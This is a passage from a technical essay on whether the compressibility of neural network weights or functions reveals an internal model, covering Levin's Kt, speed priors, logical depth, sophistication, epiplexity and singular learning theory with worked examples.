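A commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* asked how to classify a program that can check an answer but can find one only by trying every possibility. Harwood replied that a program can't check whether y = f(x) without first computing f(x). This is true of only some checks. A single division confirms that 101 is a factor of 10,403, and it doesn't require knowing the factors beforehand. A program that divides a number by 2, 3, 4 and so on until there is no remainder is a few lines long and works for every whole number above 1. It uses only a counter, with no table or number theory. For a 40-digit number, it may need up to 10^20 divisions.

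The robot on the 10-by-10 grid could use a similar method. Suppose it can sense the walls and tell when it has reached its goal. It goes to the north-west corner and then sweeps the grid row by row until it reaches the goal. This program succeeds for all 9,900 pairs of start and goal without storing any moves or coordinates. But it can take up to 117 moves, whereas the robot that subtracts coordinates never needs more than 18. A limit of 18 moves would make the sweeping robot fail for most pairs without affecting the other robot. Here, adding a time limit to the size limit does exclude a short program that has no model.

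Some slow programs contain a model. Minimax, the textbook method for perfect play in chess, considers every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to the end of the game, then picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The program is short, but its running time is exponential in the size of the board. It meets the definition of a model-like mechanism because it represents positions, updates them with each move, and can answer many different queries about them. It has none of what AlphaZero learned about openings, tactics and the relative values of the pieces. In general, a program that tries every answer contains as much of a model as it needs to check each one, which may be a full set of rules or no model at all.

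A neural network can't run very slow programs of this kind. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion for a model with eight billion parameters. Even if each operation could do a division, the model would need to generate more than six billion tokens to complete 10^20 divisions. Slow programs therefore undermine the inference mainly through the decoder, which can run for any length of time before the network answers its first query.

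### Adding the logarithm of the running time

Leonid Levin proposed a measure in 1984 that charges for both length and time. If a program p prints x in t(p, x) steps, then

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \left\{\, |p| + \log_2 t(p, x) \,\right\}.$$

*Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) motivates this measure with the example of a very short program that runs for a million years before giving an answer. At a billion steps per second, that is about 3 × 10^22 steps, which add only 75 bits to Kt. A run of 10^18 steps adds 60 bits.

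The logarithm in Kt(x) comes from a way of searching for programs. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a search whose phase i runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps. Phase 20 gives a 10-bit program 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program 32 steps. A program p that prints x in t steps finishes in the first phase whose number is at least |p| + log₂ t. Kt(x) is the smallest value of that sum over all programs that print x, so it is roughly the logarithm of the time the search takes to find x. One extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, which lengthens the search as much as doubling the program's running time.

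Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the code, which makes sense for searching but barely penalises training. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* puts the training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at 10^25 operations. If AlphaZero's training had taken that many, it would have added 83 bits to a code of a few kilobytes. By contrast, a search that has to try most settings of a billion weights would add about 16 billion bits, as many as the raw weights contain.

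Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* also notes that one could weight length and the logarithm of time differently. If each doubling of the running time added a penalty of 1,000 bits, 10^18 steps would add about 60,000 bits, enough to rule out many slow codes. But nothing about mechanisms determines how large the penalty should be, and a large penalty creates a new problem, which is clearest with a hard time limit.

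### A fixed limit can favour the table

The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. If t is well below the number of steps needed to train AlphaZero, the training program no longer counts as a description of the weights. The shortest program that does count may well be megabytes long, although nobody can rule out a short program that runs within t steps.

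The time limit does not exclude seeded programs, because pseudorandom generators are fast. Goldberg and colleagues also define versions that give the decoder random bits. Apart from small overheads, the random bits can only shorten a description, so seeded programs stay short under these versions too.

A tight limit can also make a table the shortest program allowed. Suppose the task is to say whether a number from 0 to 999 is prime, and that a step is either one division or one look at a stored table. Dividing by every whole number up to the square root takes at most 30 divisions, because the square root of 997 is between 31 and 32. Dividing only by primes takes at most 11, but the program has to store those primes at five bits each. A third program tests whether the number is even and looks up the odd ones in a table of 500 bits, and a fourth looks up every number in a table of 1,000 bits.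 With plausible lengths for the instructions, the programs compare as follows:

| Program | Instructions (bits) | Stored data (bits) | Total (bits) | Most steps per answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Divide by every whole number | 200 | 0 | 200 | 30 |
| Divide by stored primes | 200 | 55 | 255 | 11 |
| Divide by 2, then look up odd numbers | 150 | 500 | 650 | 2 |
| Look up every number | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1 |

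With a limit of 30 steps, the shortest program is the plain rule. At 29 steps it is the rule with a list of primes, at ten steps half a table, and at one step a complete table. Tightening the limit makes the shortest program longer and replaces calculation with stored answers. Under Kt, by contrast, the plain rule would still score better even if it were 2^890 times slower than the table.

A program can always fall back on a stored list of answers. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) shows that Kt(w) is at most |w| + log |w| plus a constant, using a program that contains the string w. Chess endgame tables illustrate the same trade-off between program length and running time on a huge scale, since a short program can generate them, but not fast enough to do so during a game.

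The time limit in the prime example applies to each answer, not to printing the whole list. Goldberg and colleagues similarly describe a small circuit as a compressed table with a "local decoder" that returns the bit at a given position. A neural network also has to produce each answer within a fixed amount of computation. A rule that needs more consecutive steps than the network has layers may not fit into one pass, in which case training may favour weights that store intermediate results or whole answers. Limiting the time for each answer can therefore push the network itself towards a table, although a time limit on the decoder does exclude AlphaZero's training run.

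### Speed priors

A prior assigns probabilities to possible data before any arrive. Ray Solomonoff's prior feeds coin tosses to a general-purpose computer as its program and gives x the probability that the output begins with x. A program of |p| bits then contributes 2^(−|p|), however slow it is. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which also reduces the contribution of slow programs. Filan and colleagues studied a close relative based on Kt:

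$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p, x)}.$$

Apart from a constant factor, Schmidhuber's version differs only in using 2^(−2|p|) instead of 2^(−|p|), so it penalises length twice as heavily. Filan and colleagues prove that, under their own prior, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. They also prove that, as a sequence gets longer, the share of its probability that comes from programs much slower than the fastest ones approaches zero.

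Either prior can be used to predict a sequence by guessing whichever next bit it makes more likely. Filan and colleagues show that the number of mistakes then grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length, provided that a program can compute the sequence in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of that length. The output of a strong cipher with a fixed key meets this condition. No fast predictor could do noticeably better than chance on that output, but if the program and key take 10,000 bits, the Kt-based predictor makes at most about 14,000 mistakes, even on a stretch that takes 10^18 steps to compute.

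The predictor itself is slow, so there is no contradiction. Filan and colleagues prove this by supposing that a fast program could closely approximate the prior. Always choosing the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability would then produce a sequence that is also fast to compute. The predictor should make few mistakes on such a sequence, but by construction it would be wrong every time. Their algorithm for the Kt-based prior takes doubly exponential time in general, and their algorithm for Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time.

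Speed priors therefore count a sequence as simple if a short, fast program can produce it, even if nobody could find that program in practice. They also favour the prime-testing rule over the table by a factor of more than 2^890. They give slow programs less weight but do not exclude seeded ones, and they measure how easily programs can produce data, not what those programs contain.

### Logical depth and sophistication

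In 1988, Charles Bennett and Moshe Koppel each published a measure meant to separate interesting objects from both trivial and random ones. Bennett's logical depth is the time a nearly shortest program takes to produce a string. A repeating string has little depth because a loop prints it quickly. A string of coin tosses also has little depth, because its shortest program copies it out. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, since the only very short programs known for them have to repeat the training.

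Depth measures how much computation went into producing something, regardless of what that computation achieved. The result of encrypting a short message a trillion times in succession is probably deep too, because there is no known shortcut for computing it, but it looks random and models nothing.

Koppel's sophistication measures the size of the model part of a two-part code. It is the length of the shortest program p that prints x when given some input d, where p and d have a combined length close to K(x). The program p must halt on every input. Otherwise, p could always be a small general-purpose interpreter, with the real program for x stored in d. The rule excludes such an interpreter because some inputs would make it run for ever.

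Coin tosses have low sophistication because p only has to copy d. The combined length of p and d is about K(x), so sophistication can't be much more than K(x), and for AlphaZero's weights it is a few kilobytes at most. Sophistication also allows unlimited computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the example of two mixing fluids. A computer with unlimited resources could reproduce their complicated patterns from simple laws and random starting data. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but the running time of their shortest programs grows faster than any computable function of their sophistication.

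No one can certify high sophistication in practice either. A theorem of Gregory Chaitin's implies that any system of mathematical axioms has a limit, and can't prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* puts this limit at no more than a few thousand in typical cases, while the largest AI models hold terabytes.

The obvious repair, replacing K(x) in the definition with K^t(x), makes the measure useless. An interpreter with a built-in timeout halts on every input, as Koppel's rule requires. Its length is a small constant, and d can be the shortest program that prints x within the time limit. Every string therefore has the same tiny sophistication, whether it is a row of zeros or the weights of AlphaZero.

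### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* avoids this collapse by measuring a source of data instead of a single string. It considers all programs that can, within a time limit T, both generate samples and calculate the probability of any string. For a random variable X, the best of these programs is the one with the shortest two-part code:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \text{ within } T} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}.$$

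Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the length of this program, S_T(X) = |P*|. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. If X is a series of n coin tosses, the best program assigns equal probability to every string, so epiplexity is a small constant and entropy is about n bits. If X always repeats a simple pattern, both are small.

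The treatment of pseudorandom data is what most distinguishes epiplexity from the earlier measures. Suppose a pseudorandom generator G stretches a seed of k bits to n bits, and ε is the largest advantage that any fast test has against it. For polynomial time limits, the paper proves that

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon \;\le\; H(G) \;\le\; n + c \qquad\text{and}\qquad S(G) \;\le\; c + n\varepsilon,$$

where c is a constant. For a 128-bit seed stretched to a million bits, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, although Shannon's ordinary entropy is at most 128. Both K^t and Kt also make each such output short to describe.

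The proof turns any good model of the output into a test:

1. Take any fast model P and flag every n-bit string that it would encode in at most n − s bits, saving at least s bits.
2. Each flagged string has a probability of at least 2^−(n−s) under P. Probabilities add up to one, so P can flag at most 2^(n−s) strings.
3. A string of coin tosses therefore gets flagged with probability at most 2^−s.
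4. The generator's output gets flagged with probability at most 2^−s + ε, because otherwise flagging would be a fast test that told the two apart.
5. Adding these probabilities for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n limits the average saving to about 1 + nε bits.

Therefore, no fast model can shorten the data much. The model that assigns equal probabilities already gives a total length of n bits plus a constant, so the best model can't be much longer than that one.

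This result depends on the seed being random and unknown. For one fixed output, the best program could contain the seed, and the data would again have a short description with no entropy left. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, makes a similar point about simulators. A model can learn a lot from simulated price histories, but if it also receives the simulator's code, the histories' epiplexity given that code can fall sharply.

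A second theorem shows that some data must have high epiplexity if one-way functions exist, but it is much weaker, guaranteeing only growth at least in proportion to log n. The proof pairs random strings with their keyed hashes. A model that stores the key predicts the hashes perfectly, and for some key it beats every model below a certain length. The "structure" this theorem guarantees may therefore be only a random key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* notes that logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth it estimates for some natural data.

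### Estimates from training runs

Nobody can search through all programs, so the paper estimates epiplexity by training neural networks of many sizes. It measures each network's code length with requential coding or the rougher prequential estimate, then adds the number of bits needed to encode a test dataset using that network. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and evaluating it on M test tokens takes another 2NM. For each budget of operations, the paper selects the network with the smallest total. It uses that network's code length as the estimate of epiplexity and the number of bits for the test data as the estimate of entropy.

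The prequential estimate is usually several times larger than the requential one. It is calculated by subtracting one description length from another, which is unreliable under a time limit. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) explains that a fast program for x and a fast program that turns x into y can be combined into a fast program for both. The subtraction also requires that a short, fast program for both can be split back into two such programs without losing much. This can fail under a time limit. Requential coding avoids the subtraction but takes two to ten times as long. Both methods cover only the architectures and training settings that someone has tried.

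The clearest experiments use elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a complete rule. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the networks learned quickly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. The networks could not predict Rule 30's data at all, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide in partly predictable ways. Although all three rules have equally short descriptions, only Rule 54 gave the networks much to learn, with moderate entropy, high epiplexity and continued improvement with more training.

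In another experiment, networks predicted rule 30 just four steps ahead in a row of 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. They eventually reached the best possible score, but the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This growth would be expected if the networks tried every combination of hidden values, up to 32 in all, and eliminated those that didn't fit. Epiplexity rose as more cells were hidden. High epiplexity can therefore come from a network that has learned to try every answer.

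More computation can also make epiplexity fall. In another test, networks predicted the result of running rule 54 for 64 steps, either directly or by writing out every fourth row on the way. With small compute budgets, the direct method gave the shorter total code, and its epiplexity grew with the budget as the networks presumably learned more about the moving shapes. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step method suddenly became better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly. According to the paper, such a reversal is unusual, and more computation should reveal more structure in most natural data.

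For chess, the paper compared two ways of writing down the same games. One put the moves before the final position, which is then easy to work out. The other put the final position first, and working out the moves from it is hard. With enough computation, the position-first games had higher entropy and higher epiplexity. Networks trained on them did as well as the others on chess puzzles after some further training, and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This fits the idea that networks learn more about the board from the harder order, but it is only one comparison, and according to the paper, high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

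With five billion tokens of each kind and a budget of 6 × 10^18 operations, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random in the sense that the networks could not predict it. The paper also derives a formula for larger datasets from published scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. For a trillion tokens of text and unlimited computation, the formula gives about 9 × 10^10 bits of epiplexity, or 11 gigabytes, which is about 3% of all the information in the text. The formula assumes that the scaling laws continue to hold, but with vastly more computation, a much shorter program might predict the same text by simulating the physical world that produced it.

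### More structure, longer model

Epiplexity depends on the data and a time limit, not on the circuits in any particular network. The two grid robots produce identical records of moves, so their records have the same epiplexity.

The best model may even be a table. Suppose a directory lists 1,000 people with random seven-digit phone numbers, and a dataset repeats each entry about 100 times in random order. Encoding the number again each time an entry appears would take about 2.3 million bits in total. A model that stores the directory needs only about 23,000 bits for all the numbers, and nothing shorter would work as well because the numbers have no pattern. The epiplexity of this dataset is therefore at least 23,000 bits, and the model has learned a list of stored answers. This list is "structural information" in the sense that it helps predict the data, but it doesn't model anything beyond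 the directory.

Under epiplexity, more learned structure means a longer model part for a fixed time limit, whereas people who infer a model from compressed weights treat a shorter code as better evidence. In the cellular automaton experiments, the shortest model parts were for rules 15 and 30, which gave the networks very little to learn, and the longest was for rule 54. In chess, a few lines of minimax can play perfectly given unlimited computation, but AlphaZero's network needs to store a great deal of information because it has to choose good moves quickly.

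Because the combined code for the model and data must still be short, every bit added to the model must save at least one bit in the encoded data. This is why the networks gained nothing from a longer model on rule 30. A short code for the weights alone could therefore mean that the data were simple, that they were unpredictable, that training stopped early, or that the decoder does a lot of computation. Code lengths show which of two networks has learned more only if both decoders have the same time limit and the lengths include the encoded data.

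## Compressing the function instead of the parameters

A code for a network's weights uses bits on details that don't affect what the network does. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the stored weights but not the output. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orderings, so putting the units in a random order instead of sorting them by a fixed rule adds about 8,500 bits to the shortest description of the weights.

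Rescaling has a similar effect in the many networks that use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same. Rescaling each of the 1,000 units in this way, by a power of two picked at random from 16 options, adds another 4,000 bits to the description of the weights. Some weights also have no effect on the network's output for the data in use. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and noticed that several pixels were blank in all their validation images, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value.

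Some changes to a network's weights make their description longer without changing the network's behaviour. Function complexity avoids this problem because it is the description length of the network's input-output behaviour, whatever weights produce it.

### How the two complexities relate

A program that runs a fixed architecture turns any code for the weights w into a code for the function f, at an extra cost of c bits for that program. This works for every w that computes f, including the simplest, so

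$$K(f) \;\le\; \min_{w \text{ computes } f} K(w) + c.$$

The reverse inequality, K(w) ≤ K(f) + c, fails for nearly all orderings of the 1,000 units. Every ordering computes the same function, but each needs a different program to describe its weights, and there are far too few short programs to go around.

It does hold for one set of weights. If the network has finitely many possible inputs, a decoder with a program for f can find the first setting that computes f by the kind of exhaustive search described earlier. To get a different setting, the decoder also needs that setting's place in the list of the N_f settings that compute f. Apart from small terms,

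$$K(w) \;\le\; K(f) + \log_2 N_f.$$

K(f) is therefore roughly the complexity of the simplest weights that compute f, and most of a long weight code may only specify which of many equivalent settings the network uses. This decoder would take too long to run on a real network, so even the simplest weights may have no short code that anyone could use.

### Listing the outputs of small networks

K(f) is uncomputable, but for a very small network one can write out the whole function and compress it. A network with seven binary inputs and one binary output has 128 possible input combinations, so a 128-bit string can record its output for each one. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3 × 10^38.

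Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights up to ten billion times for a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common appeared about once in 89 draws. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. Extending this pattern to all 2^128 functions gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, although no feasible sample could reach the rare ones.

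The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads the string from left to right. Measuring the size of the smallest logical formula for the function gave a similar result.

There is a general reason to expect this. If random weights produce f with probability P(f), a code can give f a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so a function that comes up often must have a short description. The converse does not hold, since a simple function can still come up rarely. The bound on description length also includes an unknown constant, which matters a good deal for a 128-bit string, so the measurements are stronger evidence here than the theory.

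A network biased towards simple functions might still generalise well for some other reason. Testing this requires varying the strength of the bias and measuring the effect on errors. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using ten-layer networks with tanh instead of ReLU. In these networks, drawing the random starting weights from a wider bell curve weakens the bias. Mingard and colleagues trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 training examples perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs.

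Networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than networks with the weaker one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity, so most of the probability still went to complex functions. Under the stronger bias, the probability of a function roughly halves with every extra bit, which cancels that growth.

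Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern in larger networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 small photographs. Such a network has too many possible inputs to list, so they estimated how densely the boundaries between its categories lie around 1,000 images. This is a much rougher measure of complexity than compressing a complete list of outputs.

The experiments are good evidence that training tends to find simple functions when simple functions fit the data. They are not evidence that a lack of space forces networks to find them, because the ten-layer networks have more than 10,000 weights, which is ample room to store 128 one-bit answers.

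### Counting the weights that do the same thing

Another approach measures what share of all possible weight settings produces the required behavior. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) explains why this share determines a description length. Suppose the sender and decoder use a shared seed to generate the same sequence of random weight settings. The sender then only has to transmit the position of the first setting that works. If a share p of all settings work, finding one takes about 1/p draws, so its position takes about log₂(1/p) bits to transmit. With a probability above 99.9%, it takes at most ten bits more than that. A network with many equivalent settings has a larger p and therefore a shorter code.

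For real networks, p is too small to estimate by drawing weights at random. Scherlis and Belrose instead start from a trained network, move away from it in many directions, and record how far they can go before the predictions change by more than a set amount. They use these distances to estimate the volume of the region around the trained network where predictions stay within that limit. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that random starting weights have a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in this region.

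That is about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 bits per parameter, which is more than the weights occupy as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so it can't be close to the shortest description. The method tends to underestimate the volume, because a few unusually long directions contribute most of it and a random sample nearly always misses them. The figure also grows with how far training has moved the weights from the range of the starting distribution. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how accurate their estimates are.

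Comparisons between networks are probably more reliable than the totals. One test compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each, one of which was also trained to do badly on a separate "poison" set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network generalised worse. It also ended up with the smaller volume, and hence the longer description, even when the measurement used only training images on which the two networks behaved alike. Its volume had been the larger of the two for much of the training, until about the point where it began to overfit.

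Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded, studies how such volumes shrink. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region in which the loss is within ε of its minimum. For small ε, apart from a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where λ is the learning coefficient. With two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second parameter is free and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Making the tolerance four times stricter shrinks the disc to a quarter of its area but the strip only to a half. Locating a point in the region therefore takes two more bits for the disc and one more for the strip.

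Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this quantity to two-part codes. The sender chooses a setting from a shared grid and describes it at a cost of log(V_total/V(ε)), so settings with more room around them get shorter codes. The best tolerance is about 1/n for n examples, because n examples can't support finer distinctions. The cost of describing the model is then

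$$\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n,$$

plus a bounded amount, where m is a small whole number that also depends on the shape of the region. In a textbook statistical model with d parameters, all of which matter, λ is d/2. With a million examples, each parameter then costs about ten bits. Neural networks have a smaller λ, so they should compress better than their parameter count suggests. The theorem assumes independent examples and a model that can match the true distribution exactly, which language models don't satisfy.

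The idea also applies, less formally, to rounding. If V(ε) is large, the weights can be rounded more coarsely without leaving the region, and each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points during training. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the number of values each weight still needed with an estimate of λ around those weights. The two rose together, and a straight line fitted them with an R² of 0.98 over much of training.

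The fit is impressive but a little loose as a test of the formula, which predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of values rather than the number itself. The two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates of λ depend on the sampling method's settings and probably differ from the true values. Both λ and the number of values rose during training, so networks that had learned more needed longer descriptions, as in the epiplexity experiments.

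### A discount for equal behaviour

Codes for weights and estimates of volume both involve distances or precisions in parameter space, which rescaling can distort. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) avoids this by using probabilities instead. It starts with a prior over complete implementations, which include the weights and the rules for rounding the network's intermediate results. It then adds up the probabilities of all implementations that have the same loss on every input in a specified set, and assigns them a code length of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the total.

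In the smallest example, three implementations have a probability of 1/3 each, and two of them behave alike. Naming one implementation takes log₂ 3 bits, about 1.58. Naming the shared behaviour takes log₂(3/2) bits, about 0.58, which is exactly one bit less.

Eamaz and Soltanalian also tested all 512 three-by-three matrices whose entries have two possible values, and all 19,683 whose entries have three. They tried each matrix with two levels of rounding for the intermediate results, on all 125 possible inputs. In the two-valued case, three of the 1,024 implementations shared the reference behaviour, which reduced the number of bits needed to specify it from 10 to 8.4. In the three-valued case, ten of 39,366 shared it, and the number fell from 15.3 to 11.9.

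Large networks have too many implementations to check individually. Checking one layer at a time doesn't help in general, because changing a layer also changes the inputs to the layers after it. Eamaz and Soltanalian therefore look for a family of changes that are provably harmless in any combination. In GPT-2, an older language model, they found 50,623 signs in the output layer that could be flipped in any combination without changing a single prediction on 23,735 stretches of text. Describing the behaviour therefore takes 50,623 fewer bits. For OLMoE-1B-7B, a newer model, the family covers 27,550 weights, and tests on fresh text put the risk that any allowed combination changes a prediction below 0.3%.

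The discount is proven, and it tightens the guarantee about error on new data. For complete four-layer language models trained for the study, it was about 1,400 to 3,200 bits and lowered the guaranteed loss by 2 to 5%. But it covers only the equivalent implementations found so far, so the remaining description length is an upper limit. The discount also depends on the declared inputs, and on the loss instead of the full output. If the loss counts only whether an answer is right, two networks that miss the same questions are treated as equivalent, even if their wrong answers differ.

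### When simplicity recovers the hidden variables

None of these measurements shows that a simple function implies an internal model. The closest result to showing this is a theorem in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025). It assumes that d hidden variables, each +1 or −1, generate the data through a reversible but possibly very complicated process. The network receives only the data and has to solve many tasks. The theorem gives conditions under which the simplest solution contains the hidden variables themselves.

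They measure a function's complexity by its degree. Any function of variables that take the values +1 and −1 can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of distinct variables, and its degree is the number of variables in the largest product. For example, z₁ + 3z₂ has degree 1, z₁z₂ has degree 2, and the majority vote of three variables, (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − z₁z₂z₃)/2, has degree 3.

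A network can solve a task directly from the data or from an internal representation that it computes first. Zhang and colleagues compare these solutions by adding up the degrees of all their parts. For a single task, the direct solution never has a higher total, because computing a representation adds to the sum. With many tasks, the representation adds to the sum only once but can reduce the degree needed for every task, so a shared representation gives the lower total if these reductions add up to more than d².

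This doesn't yet determine which representation is favored. Suppose there are two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂. One network represents them directly. Another represents z₁ and the product z₁z₂, and can recover z₂ by multiplying the two. A task whose answer is a weighted sum of z₁ and z₂ has degree 1 for the first network but degree 2 for the second. A task that also involves the product usually has degree 2 for both. If the tasks are arbitrary functions, nearly all of them involve the product, so the two representations tie. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this tie for tasks drawn uniformly from all functions.

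Even a small share of simpler tasks breaks the tie. In the main theorem, each task is a random function whose maximum degree is first drawn from 1 to d, with every value possible. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the simplest solution represents exactly the hidden variables, except for their order and signs. Because these internal states track the hidden variables and serve many tasks, they come close to meeting the full definition of a model-like mechanism.

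The assumptions are strong. Every combination of the hidden variables must be possible, and the representation must have exactly d two-valued parts. Training has to reach the global optimum. Some tasks, though possibly only a tiny share, must be plain weighted sums of the hidden variables, so the training signal reveals those variables fairly directly. Zhang and colleagues think this last condition is often unnecessary but haven't proved it.

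The result also depends on the architecture, because networks build functions from different basic pieces. A function that is simple to build in one network may be complicated to build in another. If the pieces keep the degrees the same, the theorem still holds. Otherwise, the representation that is simplest to build can scramble the hidden variables in a complicated way. ReLU networks, for example, build curves out of straight segments, and they fit a polynomial such as x² within the range of the training data but not beyond it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the ReLU functions in each layer with x or x², the networks extrapolated much better. A similar change to a transformer reduced its errors in predicting how objects move and collide at speeds and sizes that were not in its training data.

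Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that the degree of the whole function can't distinguish a direct solution from one that uses a representation, because both compute the same function. Their theorem therefore uses the complexity of each part separately, rather than that of the whole function, so its conclusion about mechanism comes from a measure that already depends on mechanism.

### One function, two mechanisms

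Function complexity alone can't reveal a mechanism, because K(f) is the same for both grid robots, as is the Lempel–Ziv complexity of their outputs. The pooling method would also put them in one group by design. Every mechanism for f takes at least about K(f) bits, whether it stores answers or calculates them, but a table can exceed that minimum by any amount.

If two networks agree on every possible input, their users will never notice a difference as long as neither network changes. In that case, one can reply that only behaviour matters. But the networks may behave differently once someone edits them or trains them further, as McDermott's table and program would if Aunt Bertha's husband changed his name.

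A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows a large network's behaviour on every input. Researchers can list 128 inputs, but not 10^120 plausible prompts. Networks that agree on every tested input may compute different functions, and how they work then affects what they do on untested inputs. Another theorem by Zhang and colleagues gives an extreme case. The training data include only cases in which few of the hidden variables are −1, and the correct answer is a product of several hidden variables. Under certain conditions on the degrees, the simplest direct solution is perfect on the training cases, but its mean squared error over all cases is above 1, which is worse than always answering 0 (an error of exactly 1). A solution built on the recovered variables makes no errors on any case.

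Limits on size and time can narrow the possibilities further. A 100-by-100 grid has nearly 100 million start-goal pairs, so a full table of moves takes about 200 million bits. A network with a million 16-bit weights has only 16 million bits, so if it solves every pair, it can't be using that table. If it also has to choose each move in a fixed number of steps, it can't be searching through possible routes one by one. But it could still use two small tables, one giving east or west for each pair of columns and the other giving north or south for each pair of rows. Together they take 40,000 bits and need at most two look-ups per move. They involve no subtraction and don't give the distance to the goal. The limits therefore rule out the crudest mechanisms but leave others, some more like a model than the rest.

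Someone who only wants good predictions may not need to know which mechanism a network uses. A short code already limits the error on new data of the same kind. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives a bound on prediction error that also holds when the new data come from a different distribution. The bound applies to Bayesian learning, which averages over all weight settings according to how well they fit the data, and not directly to a single network trained by gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues report that the two methods tend to find similar functions in small networks, so the bound may be a fair guide in practice. It doesn't settle whether an accurate predictor contains a model.

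A more promising response is to return to the weights but study the region around them instead of their length. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024), Murfet says that if rescaling were the only symmetry, it would be a "boring technical thing". He is interested in the fact that different regions of parameter space have different symmetries, which reflect different ways of modelling the data. Two networks with the same function can therefore have different volumes around them.

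Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, work this out for Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of instructions. They give each entry in the table a small chance of being misread, which turns a discrete program into a point in a continuous space. The shape of the loss around that point depends on which misreadings change the output, and for which inputs. One example is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its space has 30 directions, but for strings of one or two letters and two steps of running time, only four of them affect the loss to second order. One of the four is the instruction to stay in the "accept" state after reading an A, where one would expect an error to matter.

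This approach can distinguish a table from a rule even when both compute the same function. A table in which a separate adjustable number controls the answer for each of the 9,900 pairs on the small grid has a λ of 4,950, because all of those numbers matter. A rule that depends on ten numbers has a λ of at most 5. Murfet and Troiani conclude that Bayesian learning can favor one program over another that makes the same predictions.

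That preference is for programs with fewer parts that have to be exactly right, and such programs need not be models. The rule that follows the left wall of a maze would also have a very low λ. The geometry also reflects other features, such as whether a program corrects its own errors. Murfet and Troiani have worked through only a few very small machines. Telling a compact model from a compact trick would require knowing what the few important directions do, and a single number such as λ doesn't contain that information.

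## What inspections of networks show about length and mechanism

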